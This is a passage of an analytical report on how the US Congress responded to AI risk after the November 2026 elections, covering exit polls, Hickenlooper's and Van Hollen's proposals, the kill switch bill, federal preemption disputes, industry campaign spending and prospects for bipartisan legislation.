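Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In NBC's exit poll, nearly a quarter of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, and another third called them a major factor. Those voters preferred Democrats by 64% to 34% (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*).

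Advocates could easily read too much into this, because the question combined AI with data centres, and three in four voters didn't want a data centre in their community. Someone angry about noise and electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. Democrats were also somewhat more worried about AI before the election, so some of these voters would have voted Democratic anyway. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico attacked his opponent for "selling off Texas" to data centres, an issue unrelated to an AI takeover.

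The result still made the issue part of the party's internal politics. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. The next day, Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) released his letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. He told them that Democrats had "a two-year audition" on affordability, accountability and AI safety before the presidential election.

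Hickenlooper's letter moves from young people who can't find a first job to energy bills, farmers' water and experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident. This is close to the order Engagious recommended, which puts present worries first. The letter also asks the next leader to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves, to keep them from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". Self-improvement is the step in the argument that would make a takeover sudden, and most advocates leave it out when they talk to politicians. Hickenlooper asked only that the leader consider a ban, at the end of a list that also included competition and open-source software, but a senator had put the idea in writing to his party's leaders.

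Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that within days Senator Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers. He said recent cyber disruptions made action urgent. His plan also covered chip exports, the cost of data centres and an older competition bill, so it could appeal to senators with many different complaints about the technology industry.

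### Between agreement and law

From September to December, Johnson and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, mostly decided which bills came to a vote. Lieu hoped to pass the kill switch bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress. "This is a common sense idea", he said on 9 November. At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Bills not passed by the time Congress's term ends on 3 January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

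Democrats will control the schedule from January, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expected the party to hold as many as 56 seats, still four short. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. House Democrats cast 262 votes when they chose Jeffries as their candidate for speaker, a few of them probably from delegates who can't vote on bills, so they would need about 30 Republicans there. Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, but he may not veto a bill about testing or cyberattacks, which gives sponsors another reason to describe their bills that way.

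Existing committees are a less visible obstacle. In September some members privately objected to a select committee because it might take work from the panels they already sat on. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea for much the same reason. By the end of that month Senator Ben Ray Luján had also called for one (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper's version would "complement" the existing committees, and Van Hollen promised to strengthen them alongside his new one. Such promises make a new committee easier to create but leave the existing ones able to delay its proposals.

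Legislators who agree that the government should regulate advanced AI can also disagree about whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government, which is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepted national standards as a minimum but wouldn't support a bill that stopped states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the bill's text was still unpublished at the end of the month. In December Lieu was still preparing his own safety bill and suggested the 1996 health privacy law as a model (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That law sets a national minimum and lets states protect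 patients further.

Industry-linked campaign groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, or about $1.2 million per seat. One of the largest, Leading the Future, supported candidates who wanted light rules and a single national standard. Much of its funding came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in a year when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was calling for more oversight. Legislators who hear both messages from one company may reasonably wonder which to believe. The spending didn't prevent a Democratic victory, but politicians who vote for strict rules can expect these groups to spend some money against them at the next election.

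A small scandal over an AI program illustrates how an office might make such calculations. One of Jeffries's staff had built it to follow Democrats' posts and suggest lines for him. After Coxon's warning, it produced a memo that recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and advised against echoing Coxon, because Anthropic had given money to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he hadn't known about the program and had never used its material. The memo is therefore not evidence of his motives, though a human adviser could easily have written the same thing.

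Johnson rejected a moratorium for fear of losing to China. In December, the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin addressed that fear by proposing to stop selling advanced chips to China as well as pausing AI development at home (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Like Beall, she would protect the American lead by slowing China down. The plan depends on China being unable to get enough chips elsewhere. Her pause would also cover new data centres, which people who see AI as a competition with China consider essential.

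### Whether the alarm lasts

Some legislators remained alarmed about AI after the September news had passed. Slotkin called for a pause three months after Coxon's post, and Sanders declared a national emergency over AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members preparing bills for the new Congress on subjects ranging from copyright to kill switches.

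That breadth could also let concern about a takeover fade, because politicians may keep talking about AI while loss of control becomes one item among many. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the investigations that lawmakers have promised into ten categories, including Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. In November Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Early in December his office announced what it called the largest effort Congress had ever coordinated against corruption (*SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE*, 2026). These subjects are much easier for a committee to investigate than a future superintelligence, because investigators can subpoena a company's emails about chip sales, and a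 corruption case has culprits and victims.

Meeting in private may make it harder to keep attention on the subject. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call Schumer's decision to hold much of the Senate's 2023 AI work in private a "consequential mistake". At one of those private forums, MIRI's chief executive made the case for expecting extinction. A public hearing would have let voters hear it and see how their senators responded.

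Crises sometimes lead to laws that both parties support. Solender points to the Congress that passed large bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But the infrastructure bill took ten months and the semiconductor bill about a year and a half. The gun law came about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and the shooting explains it better than either crisis does. On this record, a slow response to September 2026 would be normal, and a fast one would probably need another incident.

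The alarm is becoming more partisan, but how far the parties split depends on the remedy. Republicans and Democrats both sponsored the kill switch, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate testing bill. Calls for a pause or a ban came mainly from Democrats and Sanders, who caucuses with them. Jacobson and colleagues had found a similar pattern among state legislators. Trump made agreement harder for Republicans when he compared fear of a takeover with the investigations into his own conduct. Democrats have their own incentives. Hickenlooper wanted a select committee partly because it would show that Democrats were "the party Americans trust", and Slotkin said Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing".

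Before the election, Democrats could demand urgent action knowing that Republicans would be blamed if nothing happened. They were also right that they couldn't force a vote. From January they can bring the kill switch bill to the House floor themselves. Any Democrat who called for action in September but doubts the bill will then have to vote on it or explain the delay.
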